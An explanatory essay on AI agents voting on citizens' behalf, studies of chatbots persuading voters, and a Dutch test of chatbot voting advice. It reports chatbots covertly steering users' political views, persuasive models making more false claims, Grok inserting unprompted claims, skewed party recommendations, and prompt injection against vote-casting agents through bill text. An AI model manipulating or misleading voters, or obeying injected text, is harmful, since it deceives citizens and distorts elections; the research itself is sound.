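Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, argues that large societies can't practise direct democracy because citizens could not form an opinion on every law, or even find the time to vote on each one. AI agents could read all the bills and vote on behalf of people who stay at home. Only about half of eligible voters took part in the 2024 European election.

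Parties also bundle unrelated policies, so a voter who likes one party's tax plans and another's energy plans has to give up one of them. Hidalgo makes this argument with Jairo Gudiño and Umberto Grandi in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, first published in 2024. They accept that bundles save voters effort, but nothing guarantees that the bundles on offer suit the voters well. An example that political scientists call the Ostrogorski paradox shows how badly they can fit. Five people each vote for the party they agree with on more issues:

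| Voter | Taxes | Housing | Energy | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Red | Blue | Red |
| 2 | Red | Blue | Red | Red |
| 3 | Blue | Red | Red | Red |
| 4 | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| 5 | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| **Majority** | **Blue** | **Blue** | **Blue** | **Red** |

Red wins the election by three votes to two, although on each of the three issues, a majority prefers Blue's policy. If digital twins voted on each issue separately, all of Blue's policies would pass.

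In *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks*, the security expert Bruce Schneier describes the ballot as a channel that loses information. A ballot with two parties can record only two answers, while twenty yes-or-no questions allow more than a million combinations. Schneier imagines a phone that has information about its owner's views and "continually votes in your name" on issues large and small. He calls this science fiction, worries about privacy and insists that people must still deliberate. Tantum Collins, who developed the idea with him, adds in *Democracy on Mars 3* that a ballot doesn't record why someone prefers an option, what they would give up for it or how long they have held that view.

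### How much the twin decides

People who write about voting twins can mean quite different things, and what matters most is what happens when the citizen does nothing.

| Version | What the twin does | If the citizen does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Recommends a vote, which the citizen may cast | No vote |
| Proxy | Votes unless the citizen overrules it | The twin's vote counts |
| Replacement | Supplies a prediction that officials count | The prediction counts, and the citizen could not have changed it |

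Lavi proposes the second version. Each agent would vote on every bill, and its owner would decide how much freedom to give it and when to step in. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo also allow for this, writing that the agents could "potentially vote on their behalf".

A digital twin can go from being a citizen's proxy to replacing her without anyone changing the rules. Suppose a parliament votes 500 times a year and she checks how her twin voted on ten of those occasions. If the twin matches her wishes 90 percent of the time, it will cast about 49 of the other 490 votes against them without her knowing.

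People may delegate their votes too readily. In liquid democracy, voters can hand their vote to someone they trust, who may pass it on to somebody else. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes two experiments in which people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted. In both, liquid democracy did worse than a simple majority vote in which everyone took part.

### The Brazilian experiment

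Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested part of the idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers on a website called Brazucracia saw two policy proposals at a time and picked the one they preferred. A volunteer might choose between curbing tax evasion and privatising more state companies. Most of the 67 proposals came from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the left-wing candidate who won, and Jair Bolsonaro, the right-wing president.

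In the data, 267 people made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, or about 33 each. The 67 proposals form 2,211 possible pairs, so the average participant had answered about 1.5 percent of them, and a digital twin would have to predict the rest.

The researchers split the participants evenly into a training group and a test group. For each choice in the training group, they wrote a short text with the person's description of themselves (such as age, sex, education, home and political orientation), the two proposals and the one the person picked. They added a second version with the proposals in reverse order. They fine-tuned six language models on these texts and had the models predict the test group's choices.

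Llama 2 predicted 76.7 percent of the choices correctly, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4 percent, Mistral 69.4 percent and Falcon 69.3 percent. BERT, an older and smaller language model, got about 50 percent, which is what a coin toss would get.

The digital twins were barely personalized, because the models had each test participant's self-description but none of their earlier choices. Two people who described themselves identically would have got the same predictions.

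The researchers compared the models with what they call the bundle rule, which assumes that people always back their own side's proposals. Under this rule, a left-wing participant picks a proposal from Lula's programme over one that isn't in it, and a conservative does the same with Bolsonaro's. The researchers split the choices by the participant's orientation and the candidate's programme, which gave four comparisons for each of the six models. The models beat the rule in 21 of these 24 comparisons. When left-wing participants faced one of Lula's proposals, the rule was right 71 percent of the time and every model was right at least 80 percent of the time.

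If the 71 percent figure is right, left-wing participants preferred something from outside Lula's programme in almost three out of ten choices, which is an argument for unbundling.

The bundle rule is an easy baseline to beat, though, because it doesn't account for which proposals are popular with everybody. A fine-tuned model can learn this from the training group. The models also correctly predicted 65 to 77 percent of choices between two proposals from the same programme, where the rule gives no answer, but some of that success may come from certain proposals being popular with nearly everyone. A harder baseline would be to always pick the proposal that won more often in the training group.

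All six models were more accurate for left-wing participants than for centrists and conservatives, and more accurate for people with a college education than for those without. Three models were also slightly better at predicting younger people. The researchers had balanced the numbers in each group before making these comparisons, so the gaps aren't simply due to more left-wingers having volunteered. This weakens the argument from turnout, because in many countries people with less education are less likely to vote, and their twins would represent them less accurately.

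#### Predicting the whole group

The researchers also examined whether a few participants plus a model could represent all 267. For each proposal they calculated a win rate:

win rate = times participants chose the proposal / times it appeared in a pair

A proposal that participants chose in 130 of the 200 pairs it appeared in has a win rate of 65 percent. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in the whole group's win rates a small sample could account for. A random 5 percent of participants, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 percent of it. Adding a model's predictions for about 51 more people raised this to roughly 75 percent. When the sample included a quarter of the participants, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points.

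This could help a town that can afford to survey only a few residents, but it is weaker evidence for counting predictions as votes. The 267 volunteers were not a representative sample of Brazilians, and predictions that match the general pattern can still get a close decision wrong, as in the earlier example, where 520 supporters became 464 predicted votes. When the researchers swapped the order of two proposals, some models kept the same answer less than 70 percent of the time, which would be a problem on a ballot.

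The latest account of the experiment, in Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (October 2026), uses the same data and models. The models are now very old. Newer ones would probably do better, but perhaps not by much if they had only a demographic description, which barely helped even Claude Opus 5.5 in the study by Park and colleagues.

### If the twins were always right

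Even if better models and more data eventually removed every mistake, people would still have reasons to vote. The most basic is that predicting someone's agreement is different from getting it.

Researchers have proposed similar AI tools in medicine to predict which treatment a patient would want if the patient can no longer decide. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* argues that even a very accurate prediction only provides information about the patient. A patient who writes down their wishes in advance also authorises others to act for them. Similarly, even if a government knows that a citizen would have voted for a tax, she has not voted for it.

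Lavi's version answers this well because the citizen appoints the agent, much as a client hires a lawyer. Britain and France already allow people to appoint someone else to vote for them. If citizens choose their twins, can dismiss them at any time and must renew the appointment periodically, the appointment counts as consent. But this can't justify making twins for people who never asked for one, including those who abstain on purpose. *Generative AI voting* expects personal voting assistants to become common, but it expressly does not recommend AI as a substitute for people who choose not to vote.

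Opinions also change during a campaign, so a twin trained in January may misrepresent its owner by June, after a scandal or a war. Updating the twin could address this, and weekly conversations with it might capture a citizen's current views better than an election every four years. Twins could also do some of the arguing, and *Habermolt* (2026) is about delegating deliberation to AI representatives. But the twins' owners would not hear the arguments. Gudiño-Rosero warns of political deskilling, in which people who trust their twins stop trying to understand what they are voting for. The twins would then have fewer considered opinions to learn from.

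A more radical reply is the philosopher Ahlstrom-Vij's "modelled democracy", in which everyone votes and a statistical model then estimates what the public would have wanted if it had been informed. The usual method is to compare people who are similar except in how much they know. Suppose 60 percent of poorly informed nurses support a tariff, but only 30 percent of well-informed nurses do. If half of all nurses are well informed, 45 percent of nurses support the tariff, and the model lowers that figure to 30 percent.

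The proposal avoids taking the vote away from people who know little, as Ahlstrom-Vij intends. But it requires someone to decide which facts a voter must know to count as informed. A nurse who knows little about trade but has seen a factory close in her town may have a good reason for her view, and the model would treat that view as ignorance.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A twin that wrongly predicts its owner's vote can become right if the owner changes their mind. Suppose 505 of 1,000 citizens support a bill and 495 oppose it. Their twins are wrong about 100 of the supporters and 60 of the opponents, so they are right about 840 people. Each twin then shows its owner the predicted vote, with reasons, and a quarter of the people whose votes were wrongly predicted switch to match the prediction. That turns 25 supporters into opponents and 15 opponents into supporters. The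 twins are now right about 880 people, and the bill has lost its majority, with 495 in favour.

If officials checked the twins against their owners at this point, they would conclude that the twins had become more accurate. To find out what had really happened, they would have to compare these citizens with others who had never seen a prediction.

Opinion polls influence people too, and few democracies would ban them altogether. In *The democratic ethics of artificially intelligent polling*, Cerina and Rouméas (2025) argue that very detailed AI election forecasts could be good for elections, and defend them against the objection that polls keep people from forming independent judgments. A voter may sensibly want to know which candidates have a chance of winning before she chooses one. But unlike a published poll, which gives everyone the same figures and which critics can dispute, a twin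 would give each owner a different message, based on data about which reasons that person finds convincing. It would be safer if the company that runs the twins did not also choose people's news.

### The secret ballot

To vote correctly, a twin needs a detailed record of its owner's political views, which raises a concern about privacy. Lavi replies that armies and banks also keep secrets on computers and mostly protect them. He adds that people care less about political privacy than they used to, and that many announce their views on social media. Lavi also suggests that anonymity matters mainly under powerful, undemocratic regimes, and might become unnecessary if power were spread among all citizens.

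The replies treat ballot secrecy as something each voter can give up, but it also protects voters from each other. Because people can't prove how they voted, a vote buyer can't check that he got the votes he paid for, and an employer can't punish workers for how they voted. A digital twin's settings would provide that proof. If most workers in a factory showed their boss these settings, those who refused would look as if they had something to hide.

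Engineers could reduce the danger by running each twin on its owner's device and using cryptography to count votes without revealing them. This would protect voters better from hackers than from an employer who asks to see the phone. Gudiño-Rosero suggests collecting less data, because a few demographic facts were enough for useful predictions about the whole group in Brazil. But a twin built that way would represent a type of voter, as Simulmatics' computer did in 1960, rather than a particular citizen. Gudiño-Rosero also warns that a system designed to represent citizens could be used to monitor and control them if the state became authoritarian. The records would already exist by then, and Lavi's condition for giving up secrecy would no longer hold.

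### Who writes the questions

Somebody has to decide what the twins vote on. In the Brazilian experiment, a lawyer led the work of selecting and editing the 67 proposals. In a real system this would be one of the most powerful jobs in the country, even if every twin were perfect. Three citizens show why:

| Citizen | Cut taxes | Build hospitals | No new debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No |
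| Bruno | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clara | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Result** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** |

Ana, Bruno and Clara each have a programme that could work. Ana would borrow, Bruno would do without the hospitals, and Clara would keep taxes where they are. But if they vote on each issue separately, two of the three will back lower taxes, two will back new hospitals and two will oppose new debt. All three policies can't be carried out together unless the money comes from somewhere else. Whoever chooses which policy to drop, or which to put to the vote first, therefore decides the outcome. Parties bundle policies partly to solve this problem, so augmented democracy would need some other institution to do it.

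Parliaments and party leaders already control the agenda, often with little scrutiny. A system of digital twins could let citizens put forward their own questions, which might be an improvement. But voters can punish a party for the package of policies it offered, and they would need similar power over whoever set the agenda in its place.

The companies that supply the models would also have influence. Suppose 40 million citizens have twins and 60 percent of these run on one company's model. If an update changes 2 percent of those twins' votes in the same direction, 480,000 votes move without any citizen changing their mind. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo put some trust in competition, because people who can switch to another supplier are harder to manipulate, but those people would first have to notice the manipulation. *Toward Web 4.0* warns that if users can delegate freely, one capable agent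 could end up with the votes of many. Gudiño-Rosero wants citizens to control the model, the code and the data of their twins, and points to Apertus and Mimir, two projects that aim for more control over AI infrastructure.

Twins also have to read the bills, so whoever drafts a bill could attack the twins with prompt injection, just as bidders could attack an AI that scores tenders. Gudiño-Rosero tested such attacks on language models that summarised a group's opinions in a joint statement, using texts from a deliberation experiment in Britain. The models were more vulnerable to attacks that looked like rational or procedural arguments than to emotional appeals or invented statistics. That is worrying for twins because legislation is full of such language.

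Lavi considers power the most serious problem with the proposal, because only people who already hold power could set the system up, and it would take that power away from them. Lavi's answer resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of heaven is worth a bet. Developing the model gives it at least a slight chance of being used, and without that it has none. The bet looks less attractive if rulers can adopt the twins and keep their power. They could, for example, let citizens' agents vote on parking and school meals while deciding everything important themselves.

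### Surprising and dismissing rulers

Rulers sometimes hold elections because they misjudge the voters. Indira Gandhi had governed India under emergency powers since 1975 and postponed an election. She called one in January 1977, apparently expecting to win, and lost both her majority and her own seat. With perfect digital twins of the voters, she would have known she would lose and could have postponed the election again.

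Augmented democracy could in principle make rulers easier to remove. The twins could vote every week on whether the government should stay, and it would fall as soon as it lost its majority. This would give voters more control than they have now, as long as the government obeyed the result and had no influence over the twins. But a government that ran the twins could retrain them until they approved of it. It could also secretly change the results, which is harder to do when party observers watch a count.

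Those who lose also have to accept the result. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues studied this in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) with 181 American online workers, who voted on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half had first spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and views. A language model used such interviews to estimate how much each interviewee supported each proposal, and was right about 82 percent of the time. Some participants then saw a map that arranged the interviewees by predicted support, and could listen to recordings of interviewees describing their experiences. The final screen told every participant that the decision had gone against their vote.

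People who saw the map trusted the decision more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and better understood how it was reached. They were also somewhat more willing to comply, although this effect was less certain. Their own opinions on the proposals hardly changed. So predictions, combined with real people's voices, may help losers accept a result. The effect on trust was much smaller, at about 0.18 standard deviations, among participants who had given an interview themselves, the group that most resembles citizens with twins. The researchers suggest that these participants felt more invested in the process and so took defeat worse.

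The researchers had also chosen which interviewees appeared on the map so that the average support matched the result they were going to announce. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. This was a reasonable way to put every participant on the losing side in an experiment, but it means that the map increased trust in opposite decisions, neither of which reflected a real count. One participant suspected that the percentages were not real, then heard their own recording and concluded that the profiles were genuine, which they were, although the researchers had selected them. A government could do the same with its citizens' twins, and people might accept that they had lost when they had not.

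### Predictions as advice

Gudiño-Rosero's thesis does not recommend handing political decisions to autonomous AI. If personal twins prove too hard to govern safely, it suggests that researchers could instead make twins of elected representatives, using speeches, votes and other public records. Citizens would then not have to give up any data. Gudiño-Rosero tried this with Swiss parliamentary records from 2003 to 2023. Agents representing members of the same party discussed twelve laws that later went to a popular vote, and produced joint statements. These statements often covered more of the party's internal views than its official communications did, but mainly for parties of the left and centre.

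Lim and Savulescu (2026), in *AI preference prediction and policy making*, separate two uses of predictions about citizens. Policymakers can treat the predictions as information, or make them part of the procedure that produces a decision. In the first case, a ministry could use a model to find likely objections to a draft policy, or to check its own belief that people will accept the policy. If the model is wrong, the ministry has wasted some time, and citizens can still object and vote. Lim and Savulescu think the worries about such uses are legitimate but manageable.

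They also think that predictions can help policymakers justify their proposals. This use should worry voters more, because a minister who can cite a prediction that the public agrees has less reason to ask the public.

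## Experiments on chatbots that persuade voters

A government that expects to lose an election can also try to change how people vote. In experiments, one conversation with a chatbot often shifts political opinions more than a campaign advertisement does. It is much less clear how many votes chatbots could shift in an election, because few people discuss politics with one for long and most of the effect fades within months.

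### Three British experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest study of this kind, three online experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Most of them talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

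People sometimes change their answer when asked a question again, even if nobody has tried to persuade them, so the researchers included a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They measured the effect as the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. The average effect was 9.4 points. Everybody may have moved a little, or a few people a lot, so this does not mean that about nine people in a hundred changed sides.

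Hackenburg and colleagues varied the chatbots to find out what made them more persuasive:

| Change | Extra effect (points on the 0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word text by the same model | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Post-training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 |
| Post-training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 |
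| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

The most successful form of post-training used a second model, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. Post-training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive. It raised the effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Small models can run on a laptop, so a party or a foreign government could build a persuasive chatbot without any AI company's permission.

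Personalisation made the chatbots little more persuasive. The researchers gave some chatbots the participant's opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also details such as age, education and party, but this never added more than one point. A government with a digital twin of every citizen might therefore gain little persuasive power from the twins, although each twin would contain far more data than these chatbots had.

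### Harris, Trump and other real candidates

Opinions on a policy may be easier to change than loyalty to a candidate. Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change support for candidates in a study that *Nature* also published in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). On a scale from 0 to 100, support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points. The effect was larger among people who opposed that candidate. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in roughly six minutes (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). About a third of the effect remained a month later.

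Lin's team ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland around their 2025 national elections, and the effect on opponents was about 10 points. Effects also reached double digits in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Many voters there had probably never thought much about psychedelics, so they had fewer settled views to change than Americans who had been hearing about Trump for years.

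The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policies than when they discussed the candidate's personality.

### Against advertisements, debaters and canvassers

Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. But results from separate studies are hard to compare because the participants and questions differ. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*.

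In August 2025 researchers showed some Americans a 30- to 60-second video in favour of letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Others chatted with one of four AI models that argued for the same policy. Support was 13.5 percentage points higher after the video than in the control group, and 20.3 points higher after a chat. On the other issue, a $15 minimum wage, chatbots increased opposition by 13.6 points and an advertisement increased it by 5.9. The second comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the minimum-wage video with a blank page, so the researchers took the advertisement's figure from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the participants.

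A second experiment, in November, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and retested Grok 4. The models shifted opinions by 12 to 19 percentage points, with Claude the most persuasive and Grok the least. The two experiments covered seven models in all, but neither compared the three models added in November directly with an advertisement.

Earlier models had done worse. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than campaign videos. In all of these comparisons, people also spent more time with the chatbot than with the video. A campaign might still prefer videos, because it can show them to people who would never start a political conversation with a chatbot.

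Newer models also persuade people better than human experts do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them and could win £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than that. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters.

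The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote almost 300 words in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. The experiments covered only text, so a candidate who speaks to voters face to face might do better than these results suggest.

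### Why persuasive chatbots get more facts wrong

In the *Science* study, the most persuasive instruction was to give people plenty of facts and evidence. It was 27 percent more persuasive than just telling the model to persuade. Chatbots given this instruction made more checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web access check all 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. But only 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Overall, the newer version was more than 12 percentage points less accurate than the older one.

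The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. These chatbots made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, almost 30 percent of them inaccurate. The average chatbot in the study made fewer than six, 16 percent of them inaccurate. A conversation with one of the most persuasive chatbots would therefore contain six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one for the average chatbot.

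The false claims seem to be a side effect. When the researchers told a version of Llama to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A model that has to keep making factual claims probably runs out of true ones and starts making false ones. If so, a developer could in principle build a chatbot that is both persuasive and accurate. But voters might not notice the difference. In the experiments with debaters, the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied.

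Chen, Kalla and Le found that instructing models to use facts made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 percentage points to 11. Some models may therefore persuade better by means other than evidence.

In the experiments by Lin's team, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. This held across countries and models, even though the researchers had told the chatbots to stay factual. Vargiu and Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in the models' knowledge. Checking each claim would not remove every such bias. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, warns in an article on AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

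### From a conversation to a vote

Suppose a million people vote, and without chatbots 49.5 percent would choose candidate A and 50.5 percent candidate B. If 20 percent of the voters each have one conversation with a chatbot that argues for A, and 3 in 100 of them switch from B to A, then 6,000 people change their vote. A's share rises by 0.6 percentage points and B's falls by the same amount, so the margin moves by 1.2 points and A wins with 50.1 percent.

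The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Effect on the margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| As above | 1.2 |
| Only a third of the switches last until election day | 0.4 |
| The 6,000 people would not otherwise have voted | 0.6 |
| Only 2 percent of voters have the conversation | 0.12 |
| B has an equally good chatbot that reaches as many people | 0 |

The 3 in 100 is also an assumption. It does not follow from the shift of 2 or 3 points that Lin's team measured, because a Trump supporter whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 on the scale will still vote for Trump. To know how many people would switch, a campaign would have to know how many are close to the middle of the scale.

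The earlier a conversation takes place before an election, the more its effect fades by election day. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A chatbot would therefore have the most effect in the last weeks of a campaign, which is also when people hear the most from the other side.

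A campaign can win by getting its supporters to vote as well as by changing people's minds. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In two experiments, the share who signed was 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points higher than in the control group. Giving people information about the issue was the most effective way to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed.

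This suggests that a party could use chatbots to raise turnout among its own supporters. But signing a petition takes a minute, and people did it straight after the conversation, while a voter may have to act weeks later. In a related experiment, an AI raised more money for a charity than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

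### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

All of these studies paid people to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade. They built an assistant that could search the web, write code and answer questions by voice, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

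One group used a normal assistant for four weeks. The researchers then secretly instructed it to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everybody. They told it to raise the subject only when relevant, for example if someone asked about jobs or money. The other groups used a normal assistant for all eight weeks. At the end, one of these groups had an openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

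| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The single percentage point is too small to distinguish from zero. One reason is that the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw a mention of it. Mentions were this rare even though the researchers had picked an issue connected with many everyday topics and, halfway through, had added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home page.

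But people who did see the arguments moved only slightly more, by about 0.07 standard deviations. The hidden remarks had a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing also explains part of the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some hidden remarks were weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the arguments in the day before the final survey, the estimated effect of seeing them was about 0.14, still well below the open conversation's 0.36.

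Users were somewhat more likely to call the assistant biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they had used it just as much during the experiment. A company could lose customers as a result, and the perceived bias would also weaken the persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, report that chatbots are less persuasive when people see them as politically biased.

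### What the elections of 2024 to 2026 have shown

None of these experiments measured whether a chatbot changed how anyone voted. Lin's team used real candidates in upcoming elections but recorded only what people said about the candidates. Researchers at MIT collected about 16 million chatbot responses during the 2024 American election and found that users could steer the answers, according to Fortune (2025). Their study examined the chatbots' responses, so it does not show how readers voted.

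By the American midterm elections of November 2026, about half of American adults were using chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a May poll in which 15 percent of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots. That is not far from the 20 percent in the example above, though some of these voters may ask only what time the polls close.

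Velez and colleagues argue that political conversations are rare. They cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, which found that only 0.51 percent were about elections or voting and about 0.01 percent were requests for a voting recommendation. The share of people who have such conversations may be larger than the share of conversations. Someone who starts ten conversations a week, half a percent of them about the election, would have one about the election roughly every twenty weeks, and the example assumes only one.

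Some voters did get direct advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor. Claude told her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than the council member Nithya Raman. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman went on to the final round, but a single case cannot show whether such advice affected the result.

Chatbots could also affect elections by getting basic information wrong. Wilkins (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* that a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides found error rates as high as 48 percent. A voter who believes a wrong deadline may lose her vote even if no one tried to influence her.

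People who fear AI's influence often cite Romania's 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a nationalist who had been well behind in the polls, came first in the opening round on 24 November with about 23 percent. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the second round. It cited undeclared campaign money and the opaque use of digital technologies, including AI. Intelligence documents had described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu, with thousands of accounts and paid influencers.

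The case shows that a court can cancel a national election over suspected online manipulation, but not that AI persuaded Romanians to vote for Georgescu. The documents mainly covered who spread videos and who paid for it, and TikTok's recommendation system uses AI very differently from a chatbot that argues with a voter. Measuring the campaign's effect would have required comparing its audience with similar people who had not seen it. Georgescu also had supporters who were angry with the established parties for reasons of their own.

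The annulment did some harm even if the court was right. It cancelled an election already under way, and voters had to wait until May 2025 for a new one, in which Georgescu could not stand. Steering by AI is hard to prove or rule out, so a government that has lost an election could use the accusation as an excuse to ignore the result.

### Small effects or large ones

Those who expect small effects can cite decades of research on campaigns. Most voters in a national election already have a party or a firm opinion, and they hear from both sides. Personalisation produced only a small gain in the *Science* study, which suggests that knowing a lot about a voter is less useful than people feared when they predicted that targeted advertising would transform elections. The eight-week experiment also fits this view. Participants used an assistant almost every day, but it barely changed their opinions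 on an issue that few of them had thought much about.

Those who expect large effects reply that an assistant can talk to the same person for years, while an advertisement ends after a minute. People tell it their worries, may trust it more than any politician, and talk to it in private, so rivals cannot answer what it says. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues add that the companies behind the best models could gain power even if every party had equal access to the models, because the companies decide which positions their models will argue for.

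The two sides disagree partly about whether small influences add up. Velez and colleagues found no growing effect in their weekly surveys. People whose earlier conversations suggested more chances to raise the subject received more than twice as many persuasive messages, but their views shifted no more than other people's. This is the best evidence so far against the idea that constant conversation slowly changes people's minds, but the study covered one issue over eight weeks and used a deliberately cautious assistant that had not been post-trained to persuade. It is also weak evidence about people who ask their assistant how to vote.

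On present evidence, small effects seem more likely than large ones in a competitive election where voters use several chatbots and hear from rival campaigns. A small effect can still decide a close race. In the example, B led by one percentage point, and 6,000 voters in a million were enough to reverse that lead.

Velez and colleagues' expectation depends on users leaving a biased chatbot and on outsiders auditing its answers, and a government could prevent both. In May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball, people noticed quickly and newspapers wrote about it. If a state allowed only one assistant, built it into every public service and punished anyone who published an audit, users could not leave it or compare its answers with another assistant's. European law restricts some kinds of political manipulation,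 but such a state would write its own rules.

The assistant in the eight-week experiment had instructions to take a side, and an auditor could in principle find them. A Dutch test of chatbots as voting advisers found that a chatbot can also favour some parties when nobody has told it to.

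## The Dutch test of chatbots as voting advisers

On 21 October 2025, eight days before a national election, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters not to ask chatbots which party to choose. It had tested four popular chatbots on invented voters, and the chatbots put one of the same two parties first more than half the time. The authority did not think anyone had intended this.

### The invented voters

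The four chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. The authority built voter profiles from the statements in StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two online tools that help Dutch people compare parties. Each profile was a set of opinions that matched one party's. The authority asked the chatbots for the three best parties for each profile, then checked whether the advice fitted the party that the profile was based on. *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026) describes the method.

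Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) lists 15 parties in parliament. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) puts the number of profiles at 1,500, which would be 100 per party. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien's *Fact check* (2025) gives 200 per party, or 3,000 in all. The equal numbers matter more than the total, because if the same number of profiles matched each party, an accurate adviser would have put each party first in one case in 15, or 6.7 percent.

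The far-right PVV, led by Geert Wilders, came first in about 30 percent of cases, and GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and Labour, in about 25 percent, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) gives their combined share as over 56 percent, and over 80 percent for one chatbot. The two parties' combined share should have been 13.3 percent.

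Even if every PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA profile got the right answer, that would explain only 13 of the 56 percentage points, so at least 43 in every 100 first recommendations went to a party the profile had not been built to match. For the worst chatbot, this minimum was about two in three.

D66 (progressive liberals), the VVD (conservative liberals), the Socialist SP and the animal-rights party PvdD came first much less often than the two favourites. The Christian democratic CDA, the farmers' party BBB, the orthodox Protestant SGP and DENK, which campaigns against racism, hardly ever came first. A voter who agreed with the CDA on everything could still get another party as the first recommendation.

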